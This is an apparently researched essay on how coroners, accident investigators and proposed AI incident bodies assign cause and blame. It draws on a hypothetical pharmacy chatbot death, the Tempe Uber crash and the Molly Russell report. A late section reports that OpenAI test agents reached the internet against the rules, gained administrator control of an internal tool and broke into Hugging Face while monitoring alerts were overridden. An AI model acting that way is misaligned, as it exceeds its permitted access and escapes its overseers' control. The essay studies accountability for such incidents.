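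The reply therefore only partly succeeds. Norms influence which facts an investigator looks for and writes down, but whether the check was off, or whether a pharmacist would have corrected the system's reply, is a matter of evidence. An investigator can also reduce the influence of norms by fixing the questions before anyone knows the answers. For an AI incident, these might include what the system generated, which settings had changed, which version was running, what tests the developer ran before release, and what the user wrote. The questions would still reflect a view of what usually matters, but that view would be the same for every company, and the answers would include contributions from people who broke no rule.

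### Judgments about AI systems, users and developers

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments with stories about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 for how far it caused the losses and how much it was to blame. This table gives the averages from the second experiment for two versions of the story:

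| Version | AI: cause | AI: blame | User: cause | User: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 79.5 | 73.7 | 50.9 | 49.7 |
| User orders the hacking | 62.2 | 47.4 | 82.0 | 86.7 |

When the user ordered the hacking, participants still saw the AI as a substantial cause but blamed it noticeably less. Even people without legal training can evidently separate cause from blame to some extent.

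Participants' causal ratings nevertheless depended on who was acting. In Carro and Lagnado's study, a person who did the hacking on an AI's orders scored about 84 as a cause, while an AI that did it on a person's orders scored 62. Chockler and Halpern's definition would not distinguish between them if the outcome depended on each in the same way.

The amount of detail about the software also seemed to matter. In another experiment, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the user had only asked for money, the user's causal rating fell from 50.9 to 25.0, although the user had done the same thing. The two ratings come from separate experiments, so differences between the participants may explain some of the drop. Still, a report that describes an AI system component by component and mentions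 the people around it in a single line may lead readers to see those people as less of a cause.

Carro and Lagnado also added the developer to the story. In one version, the developer's tests showed that the AI could attack banks, and the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In another, the developer ran no such tests. Participants gave the developer similar ratings for cause and blame in both versions, which suggests they did not accept ignorance as an excuse. The comparison is imperfect because the user ordered the hacking in the first version and only asked for money in the second.

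### Who responds after an AI incident

After an incident, the companies involved are often the only ones who know what happened. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined how such companies and others responded to 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Those responses indicate who had to account for the harm in public, which is a separate question from who was legally at fault.

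The database's editors had tagged responses to only 48 of the incidents. A single organisation both developed and deployed the system in 45 per cent of all incidents, but in only 33 per cent of those with a response. Incidents in which nobody knew the developer or the deployer made up 9.4 per cent of the total and 29 per cent of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes, and the responses came from people such as victims, parents and legislators. Only 5 of the 163 reports tagged as responses were official statements that met the database's definition of a response.

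Richards and colleagues caution that the database relies on news coverage, almost all of it in English, so these percentages do not represent AI incidents in general. With only 48 incidents, the gap between 45 and 33 per cent is about six cases. Even so, knowing which company built and ran a system does not guarantee that the company will explain what happened. They found no responses for the typical case in which another business deploys a big technology company's language model, which is close to the arrangement between the pharmacy chain and its developer.

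When companies did comment, they often blamed someone else. After software for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. That may well be true, but it is both a statement about causes and a defence. An investigator who relied on such statements would record whichever causes suited the companies that chose to speak. To test the developer's statement, an investigator would have to find out what the hospital had changed and whether the change affected the errors.

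### The model as a cause

Inquests regularly record causes that nobody could blame, such as an infection or asbestos fibres, so it is reasonable to record a model's reply as a cause too. In Chockler and Halpern's framework, a cause is always a fact about what happened, such as "Suzy threw". The cause of the pharmacy death is therefore, strictly, that the assistant generated the instruction, and naming only "the model" would not state a cause.

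Chockler and Halpern also discuss a child who pokes a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father. The child has a responsibility of 1, but his degree of blame may be 0 because he had no idea this could happen. Degree of blame depends on what the agent believed before the act. If an AI model has no beliefs, its degree of blame is undefined rather than 0, which is different from a finding of innocence. The coroner doesn't have to settle whether models have beliefs, because the causal finding is the same either way.

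Readers may still blame the model. According to Cushman (2008), people's judgments of blame depend on both an agent's mental states and its causal connection to the harm. A record that lists the model's reply as a cause gives readers the causal connection, and they may assume the mental states.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied who receives such blame when an AI system cannot legally bear it. They gave each of 199 Americans two invented cases of harm involving generative AI and asked them to divide the fault, by percentage, among the victim, the AI's deployer, its user and the AI itself. Of the participants whose answers passed the checks, 36 per cent gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One participant gave 65 per cent to an AI system that had deleted a business's data, and thought the company behind it deserved no separate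 blame.

The researchers then told all participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. If the deployer should answer for its system, the AI's share ought to have moved to the deployer. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73 per cent), at least part of that share went to the victim or the user. Some of those participants had scaled up everyone's share in proportion. By a stricter measure that allows for this, the victim or the user was given extra blame in 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent). One participant raised the victim's share from 10 to 25 per cent and cut the deployer's from 40 to 30.

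No comparison group divided the fault a second time without hearing about the law, so some people may have changed their minds for other reasons. The results are still worrying for the pharmacy case, in which the woman who died was also the user. A reader who first blames the assistant and then remembers it is only software may conclude that she should have known better than to trust it.

Avoiding verbs like "decided" may not stop readers from blaming the AI. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between blaming the AI and thinking that everyday AI systems can plan or feel, so people seem able to blame an AI without believing it can do either.

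It would probably help more to record the human decisions alongside the model's reply. Whether the record describes the model's part at the level of output, tendency, training or release, it can also state who supplied the model and who had switched off the check. It should describe the patient's part just as exactly. The neutral narrative begins with her asking whether she could restart the medicine, so readers learn that she sought advice before she took the tablets.

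## What the finding is used for: prevention and lawsuits

When the inquest into the pharmacy patient's death ends, other customers may still be asking the assistant about their medicines, and her family may be thinking of suing. The coroner can write to the companies about the danger to those customers. The family would have to sue in another court, but they can draw on what they learned at the inquest.

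### The duty to report a risk

According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's 2026 guidance, *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths*, a coroner must send a prevention report if the investigation reveals something that makes them concerned about a risk of other deaths and they believe someone should act to reduce that risk. The threshold for concern is fairly low. Whether anyone should act is partly a matter of opinion, so two coroners could reach opposite views on the same facts without either being wrong.

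A coroner can write a prevention report about a risk even if its source did not contribute to the death under investigation. These reports can therefore cover much that coroners have to leave off the Record of Inquest. In the pharmacy case, there was a 42 per cent chance that the developer's March update contributed to the patient's death, which is too low for the coroner to include the update in the Record. But the update also quadrupled the rate of dangerous replies to her message. That endangers other patients whether or not it harmed her, so the coroner could report it to the developer.

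The guidance describes these reports as "ancillary to the inquest procedure and not its mainspring". Coroners may not lengthen an inquest just to gather evidence for a report, use a report to express disapproval, or recommend a remedy. The Chief Coroner's template, *Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, gives the coroner 250 words to explain the concern and why the recipient "is responsible for taking action". "Responsible" here refers to future action, so the pharmacy chain can be responsible for next month's replies even if it was not at fault for Saturday's.

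The ban on recommendations suits AI systems quite well, because a coroner will rarely know whether it is better to retrain a model, rewrite its instructions or restore a human check. But it also lets the recipient choose whichever remedy costs least.

Coroners usually send a prevention report within ten working days of the end of the inquest, or earlier if the matter is urgent. If the chain has already removed the danger by switching the pharmacist's check back on, the coroner no longer has a reason to write to the chain. The coroner could still write to a national body if other pharmacies might have the same weakness. Companies therefore have a good reason to fix a fault before the hearing, although outsiders may then have no prevention report to learn from.

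### Replies and their effects

A recipient has 56 days to reply, unless the coroner allows more time. The reply must set out what the recipient has done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why it proposes to do nothing.

The coroner cannot make anyone act. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, a coroner has no power even to chase a missing reply or ask for more detail about a vague one. The coroner may tell the bereaved family, in neutral terms, that no reply has come, and may forward a poor reply to a regulator. Coroners also cannot withdraw a report sent by mistake. A recipient who thinks the report is wrong can say so in the reply.

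The main sanction is publicity. The Chief Coroner publishes most reports and replies, and may also list the names of those who miss the deadline. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)* explains that a name comes off the list once the reply arrives. This gives those who missed the deadline a reason to reply, but it also means nobody can use the list to find out how often a company has been late.

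France, Aronson and colleagues studied reports from 2013 to early 2022 on deaths involving medicines and found that about half of the expected replies were missing from the judiciary's website. Some organisations may have written replies that were not published, so the true response rate was probably higher.

Most deaths do not lead to a prevention report. Albion Chambers' *Summary of the ONS article on PFD reports for suicide* gives 164 reports for 2021 and 2022 together, when England and Wales registered about 5,000 suicides a year. That is fewer than two reports for every hundred suicides. There may have been nothing to fix in many of the other cases, but reports this rare are a poor guide to how common a danger is.

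It is much harder to find out whether the reports save lives. Google replied to the Barber report on time, but its letter would not have helped the coroner get the missing data. NHS England's reply in the Tuikubulau case was more useful because it promised to send advice to the 111 and 999 services, but a promise of advice does not itself shorten the wait for an ambulance. Recipients describe their own actions in these replies, and the coroner has no power to check what they say.

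### The Molly Russell report

The report on Molly Russell's death is a good test because its recipients were large, the case drew public attention, and several years have passed. Andrew Walker sent it on 13 October 2022 to the government and to Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter. The BBC's *Molly Russell* lists his concerns that platforms did not separate children from adults, check ages at sign-up or match content to a child's age, and that they used algorithms to supply content together with adverts. He was also concerned that parents could not see or control what a child viewed, or link the child's account to their own.

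Walker's prevention report raised the issue of algorithms, which the formal conclusion had not mentioned. In the report, Walker also wrote "I recommend that consideration is given" to setting up an independent regulator. Current guidance would not allow this recommendation, because coroners may now only identify the concern.

The judiciary's website has Walker's *Molly Russell* (2022) and replies from all five recipients. The replies were due by 8 December, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Twitter's *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2023) is dated 9 February, two months after that deadline, though Walker could have granted an extension.

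Meta's *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2022) came from the Irish company that runs Instagram in the UK, although Walker had addressed his report to California. It described the "tailored experience" that Instagram already gave teenagers. New users under 16, for example, started on the strictest setting for sensitive recommendations, but existing users were only prompted to choose it. Instagram also encouraged teenagers to switch to another topic if they had been looking at one kind of post for too long. Meta did not propose separate platforms for children and adults.

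Meta replied that algorithmic ranking was "almost ubiquitous on the modern internet" and that users could choose a feed in date order. It also reported removing 1.7 million Instagram accounts in the second half of 2021 because their users could not or would not show that they were at least 13. Without an estimate of how many under-age accounts remained, that figure doesn't show how well the age checks worked.

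The letter addresses all six concerns, but it is weak evidence that the inquest changed Instagram, because Meta had already introduced most of the features it described.

The Molly Rose Foundation, the charity set up in Molly's name, called the replies "underwhelming and unsurprising" in *MRF Comments On Social Media Responses To Prevention Of Future Deaths Report*. It gave Pinterest some credit for planning to have an outside company check its content. Merry Varney, the family's solicitor, said harmful posts Molly had seen were still on Instagram, and thought the government had relied too heavily on its Online Safety Bill. Donelan (2022), the minister who replied for the government, had written that the case showed exactly why platforms should be held to account.

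That bill became the Online Safety Act 2023, which gave coroners a way to obtain online evidence through Ofcom and required platforms to protect children. The bill was already before Parliament when the inquest began, so the Act cannot be credited entirely to Walker's report.

The Foundation tested the platforms in May and June 2025, shortly before the children's duties took effect. *Pervasive-by-design* describes how its researchers opened accounts as a 15-year-old girl, engaged with posts about suicide, self-harm and depression, and then watched what the software recommended. They judged 97 per cent of 300 Instagram videos and 96 per cent of 342 TikTok videos likely to be harmful.

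These figures need some care because the count included videos that the researchers thought harmful mainly in large amounts, and the Foundation accepts that its accounts did not behave like a typical teenager's. TikTok had not received Walker's report, so only the Instagram figure could show whether a recipient had changed. Even so, Meta had told Walker about a feature to move teenagers on from a single topic. That feature should have helped an account that had been looking at depressing posts for some time, but it apparently did very little.

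### How a cause becomes an accusation

The Russell inquest also showed how people outside the court use a finding of cause. Molly's family said in *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety*, a statement from their solicitors, Leigh Day, that technology platforms had been "formally held responsible for the death of a child". The Foundation later wrote that the platforms had been held "directly responsible". Walker had found that online material contributed to Molly's death, but the law did not allow him to find anyone liable for it.

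The family's description is natural enough in ordinary English, but it suggests that careful wording on the Record won't stop people from reading blame into a cause, particularly when the companies are famous.

A civil court makes its own findings and does not have to follow a coroner's conclusion, so a company criticised in the press after an inquest can still win a lawsuit. But the hearing is public, and in the pharmacy case the family's solicitor could receive the chain's records, hear an employee explain who switched off the check, and learn which documents to ask for in a later claim. The rule on wording prevents an early verdict on the chain's negligence, but it does little to keep the evidence from the family.

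Most people would probably think that fair. The drawback is that the chain's lawyers will prepare its witnesses with a lawsuit in mind, so the witnesses may be less forthcoming.

### Legal protection for accident investigators

Air accident investigators face the same difficulty, and their rules go further than an inquest's. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, makes prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation. Countries must keep any proceedings about blame or liability separate from the investigation. They must also withhold cockpit voice recordings, witness statements and some other records from anyone outside the investigation, unless a competent authority decides the case for disclosure outweighs the likely damage to future investigations.

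This protection can also keep evidence from a coroner. After a helicopter crash in Norfolk killed four people in 2014, the coroner demanded the cockpit recording from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. The High Court ruled in 2016 that she had no power to demand it. It added that coroners should not normally repeat the official investigation of an air accident unless there is credible evidence that it was incomplete, flawed or deficient.

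American law also bars anyone from using any part of a National Transportation Safety Board report as evidence in a civil action for damages over the accident (49 U.S.C. § 1154). The Board's regulations apply this bar to the reports in which it gives its view of the cause, but leave courts free to admit its investigators' factual reports. A family can therefore use the measurements and recorded data but has to prove the cause with its own experts.

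England has no equivalent bar on using official accident reports in lawsuits. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), the Court of Appeal allowed a family to use the official report on a biplane crash as evidence when they sued the pilot.

If the UK created an AI investigator modelled on Annex 13, an employee of the pharmacy chain might talk to it more freely than to a coroner. But the coroner might then be unable to obtain the employee's statement, and would have to question the employee again in public.

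### The Tempe crash

The Safety Board has already stated the cause of a death involving an automated system. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing its automated driving system in the car, with an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel to take over if necessary.

The Board's 2019 report gives the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because she was looking at her phone during the trip. It then lists contributing factors:

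- Uber's procedures for assessing safety risks were inadequate, its supervision of operators was ineffective, and it lacked adequate ways to deal with operators who came to rely too much on the automation. The Board attributed all of this to an inadequate safety culture.
- Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.
- Arizona's transport department did not oversee the testing of automated vehicles sufficiently.

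Much of this language is too judgmental for an ordinary inquest. The Board also ranks the causes, which coroners don't have to do. By choosing a single probable cause, it invites the kind of blame that swayed Alicke's students when they had to name one primary cause.

The software is almost invisible in the Board's list of causes, although the investigators had examined it closely. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting where she would go. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. A coroner's neutral narrative might have read:

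> The automated driving system detected Ms Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not classify her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's own emergency braking while this system was in use. The operator was looking at her phone.

This version would tell other developers more about the system, and it doesn't place the operator above the company. But it omits Uber's supervision of its operators, which the Board was right to examine. To include that in neutral words, a coroner would have to describe what the supervisors did, such as how often they checked recordings of operators at work.

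The legal consequences fell mainly on Vasquez. Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's daughter and husband less than two weeks after the crash, so no court decided whether the American bar on using the Board's reports in lawsuits applied to their claim. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

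Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber eight months before the Board announced its findings, so that decision cannot have been based on the Board's ranking. Vasquez was charged after the findings came out, and they may or may not have influenced the charge. The bar would not have helped her, because it applies only to civil actions for damages.

### Inspectors for self-driving vehicles

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles. Their job is to understand and reduce the risks, not to establish blame or liability. They will be able to enter premises, examine vehicles and demand information without depending on a company's goodwill.

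The inspectors have not started work yet. They can investigate only incidents involving vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving, and the government plans to start the authorisation scheme in the second half of 2027. The Act does not cover other AI systems, so the inspectors would not investigate the pharmacy case.

### Proposals for an AI investigator

Several groups have proposed investigators for AI incidents in general, but they have said much less about liability than about the investigations themselves.

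*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called for an independent investigation agency. Companies would have to report certain incidents, and anyone could report others. An independent board would look for the root cause of significant incidents. It would also make safety recommendations, which a coroner may not do. The executive summary contains no proposal on whether an injured person could use the board's findings in court.

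Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a more modest scheme, a voluntary national hub where AI companies and whistleblowers could report dangerous capabilities and near misses. It would probably sit within NIST, the US standards agency. A voluntary scheme depends heavily on what companies think will happen to the information they hand over.

In spring 2026 the Aspen Policy Academy published a plan for Utah, which lets some AI companies test products with exemptions from certain rules. According to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*, officials, developers and industry experts would investigate harmful incidents together. The aim would be prevention rather than enforcement, and participating companies would pledge to publish the findings. The article mentions no protection from lawsuits.

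A company that kept that pledge could publish a claimant's best evidence. Companies might still accept this because they want the exemptions, which is a reason to try the idea in Utah before expecting it to work elsewhere. Michelle Sipics, who wrote the plan, argues that openness earns public trust. That argument may persuade a company whose chatbot gave a silly answer, but is less likely to persuade one facing a claim over a death.

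The calls became more urgent after OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported that experts wanted a new federal agency to investigate such incidents, and one warned that "luck is no substitute for the law". Members of Congress had already proposed a bill to let federal authorities halt AI models and another to require independent security audits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), but neither would establish what caused a particular incident.

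The official inquiries that followed have no duty to avoid blame. Senator Josh Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" when he opened his inquiry (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). The Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, who can take companies to court, are also investigating. OpenAI's lawyers will presumably read every answer before the company sends it to investigators.

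In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) examine nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries. They treat the choice between a regulator and a body with no regulatory powers as one of the main decisions in designing a system for AI. The Safety Board has no regulatory powers, so it can investigate and make recommendations but cannot fine anyone. A regulator can force a company to act on its findings, but companies have more to fear from telling it the truth.

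### The objection to starting with the model

In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to a common way of describing the OpenAI incident. They argue that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour rather than management's decisions risk "building the company's defense for it". An investigator who spends months asking why an agent broke in may treat the break-in as a mystery, even if someone at the company could have stopped the test.

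They support this with a timeline from OpenAI's own disclosures. On 26 May an OpenAI team saw an agent posting on a message board and reaching the internet in ways the rules did not allow, but did not shut it down. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised that the test could continue. Another alert on 5 July showed that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of an internal tool. OpenAI applied partial fixes and resumed the tests on 7 July. The intrusion into Hugging Face began three days later, and the last active copy of the models ran until 29 July.

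The timeline is strong evidence that human decisions belong in the account. Its dates are more persuasive than its loaded headings, such as "Initial warning signs ignored" and "Monitoring alert overridden". In an ordinary inquest, a coroner could write that OpenAI "resumed the tests on 7 July, two days after the alert". OpenAI could then answer with evidence of what it knew and why its staff thought the fixes were sufficient.

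Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues describe outputs as simply the result of human processes and decisions. In a sense, that is true of the pharmacy reply, but they go too far if they mean that an investigator can ignore the model. The coroner would still need to rerun it to find out how often it gave that reply, and whether the March update had made the reply more frequent. Without reruns, a company could truthfully describe its decision to release the model and leave out what the decision led to.

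Two experts interviewed for WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* seemed to disagree about the same incident. One called it "a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". The other thought the AI did the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". Both could be right, since people can remove a safeguard without telling the AI what to do next. A causal account should include both facts, just as the pharmacy narrative includes both the missing check and the reply.

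### Fear of lawsuits

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database in the hope that companies would contribute their own incidents. Eight years later, few have. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) attributes this largely to tort law, under which people sue for harm that others have caused them. A claimant has to establish a harm, and a company's honest internal account of how its AI system hurt someone would help the claimant do so. The companies that best understand these failures therefore have a strong reason not to record them.

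His argument is plausible, and recent events have probably strengthened the fear of lawsuits. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial about social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar lawsuits waiting on the result. Florida sued OpenAI in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* reports that eight more states followed in October, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. But McGregor has not measured how much this fear matters. Companies might also keep quiet to protect their reputations, or because nobody requires them to share anything.

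*Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database* reports a worry that broad reporting requirements would increase the risk of litigation. One remedy would be to protect companies that disclose incidents. In *Liability Rules and Standards*, NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, raises the possibility of giving them safe harbours or liability waivers.

McGregor, however, suggests that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements in a way that does not increase liability. That could make products safer, but it might also hide the reasoning from everyone else. Neither a coroner nor a claimant can demand a company's confidential legal advice. The original chat logs would not become confidential just because a lawyer had read them, but the company's explanation of what went wrong might.

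That explanation could decide whether the pharmacy patient's family have a claim. They could get the conversation from her phone, but they could not compare two versions of a model that only the developer holds. Legal protection would then help future patients partly by disadvantaging the family of one who has already died, and the family might reasonably ask why they should accept that for the sake of the developer's other customers.

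McGregor cites aviation as the model of a blameless safety culture. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline must also compensate the family of a passenger killed in an accident on an international flight, up to a set amount, even if it was not at fault. Families therefore depend less on investigators' opinions as evidence, which makes it fairer to keep those opinions out of court. Protecting AI companies in the same way without comparable compensation would copy only the part of the arrangement that favors companies.

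The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Strict liability could work alongside no-blame investigations, though the two seem opposed. Victims would be compensated through strict liability, while protected investigations would provide the lessons. The bill would not cover a single death like the pharmacy patient's.

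Strict liability makes the inquest harder to copy. If a claimant has to prove only that a model caused the harm, even a neutrally worded finding that the model's reply contributed to a death would decide nearly the whole case. The developer would then have the same reason to resist that finding as it now has to resist a finding of negligence.

The American distinction between facts and opinions is a partial answer. An AI investigator could protect staff interviews and its own view of the cause, while giving the family the logs, the settings and the results of reruns. A result such as "12 of 200 replies" is a measurement that both sides could repeat on equal terms, but only if the developer preserved the model version and let the family's expert run it.

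Protecting companies also does little for their employees. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues write that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. An employee who knows why someone switched off the pharmacist's check may worry more about losing their job than about the chain being sued.
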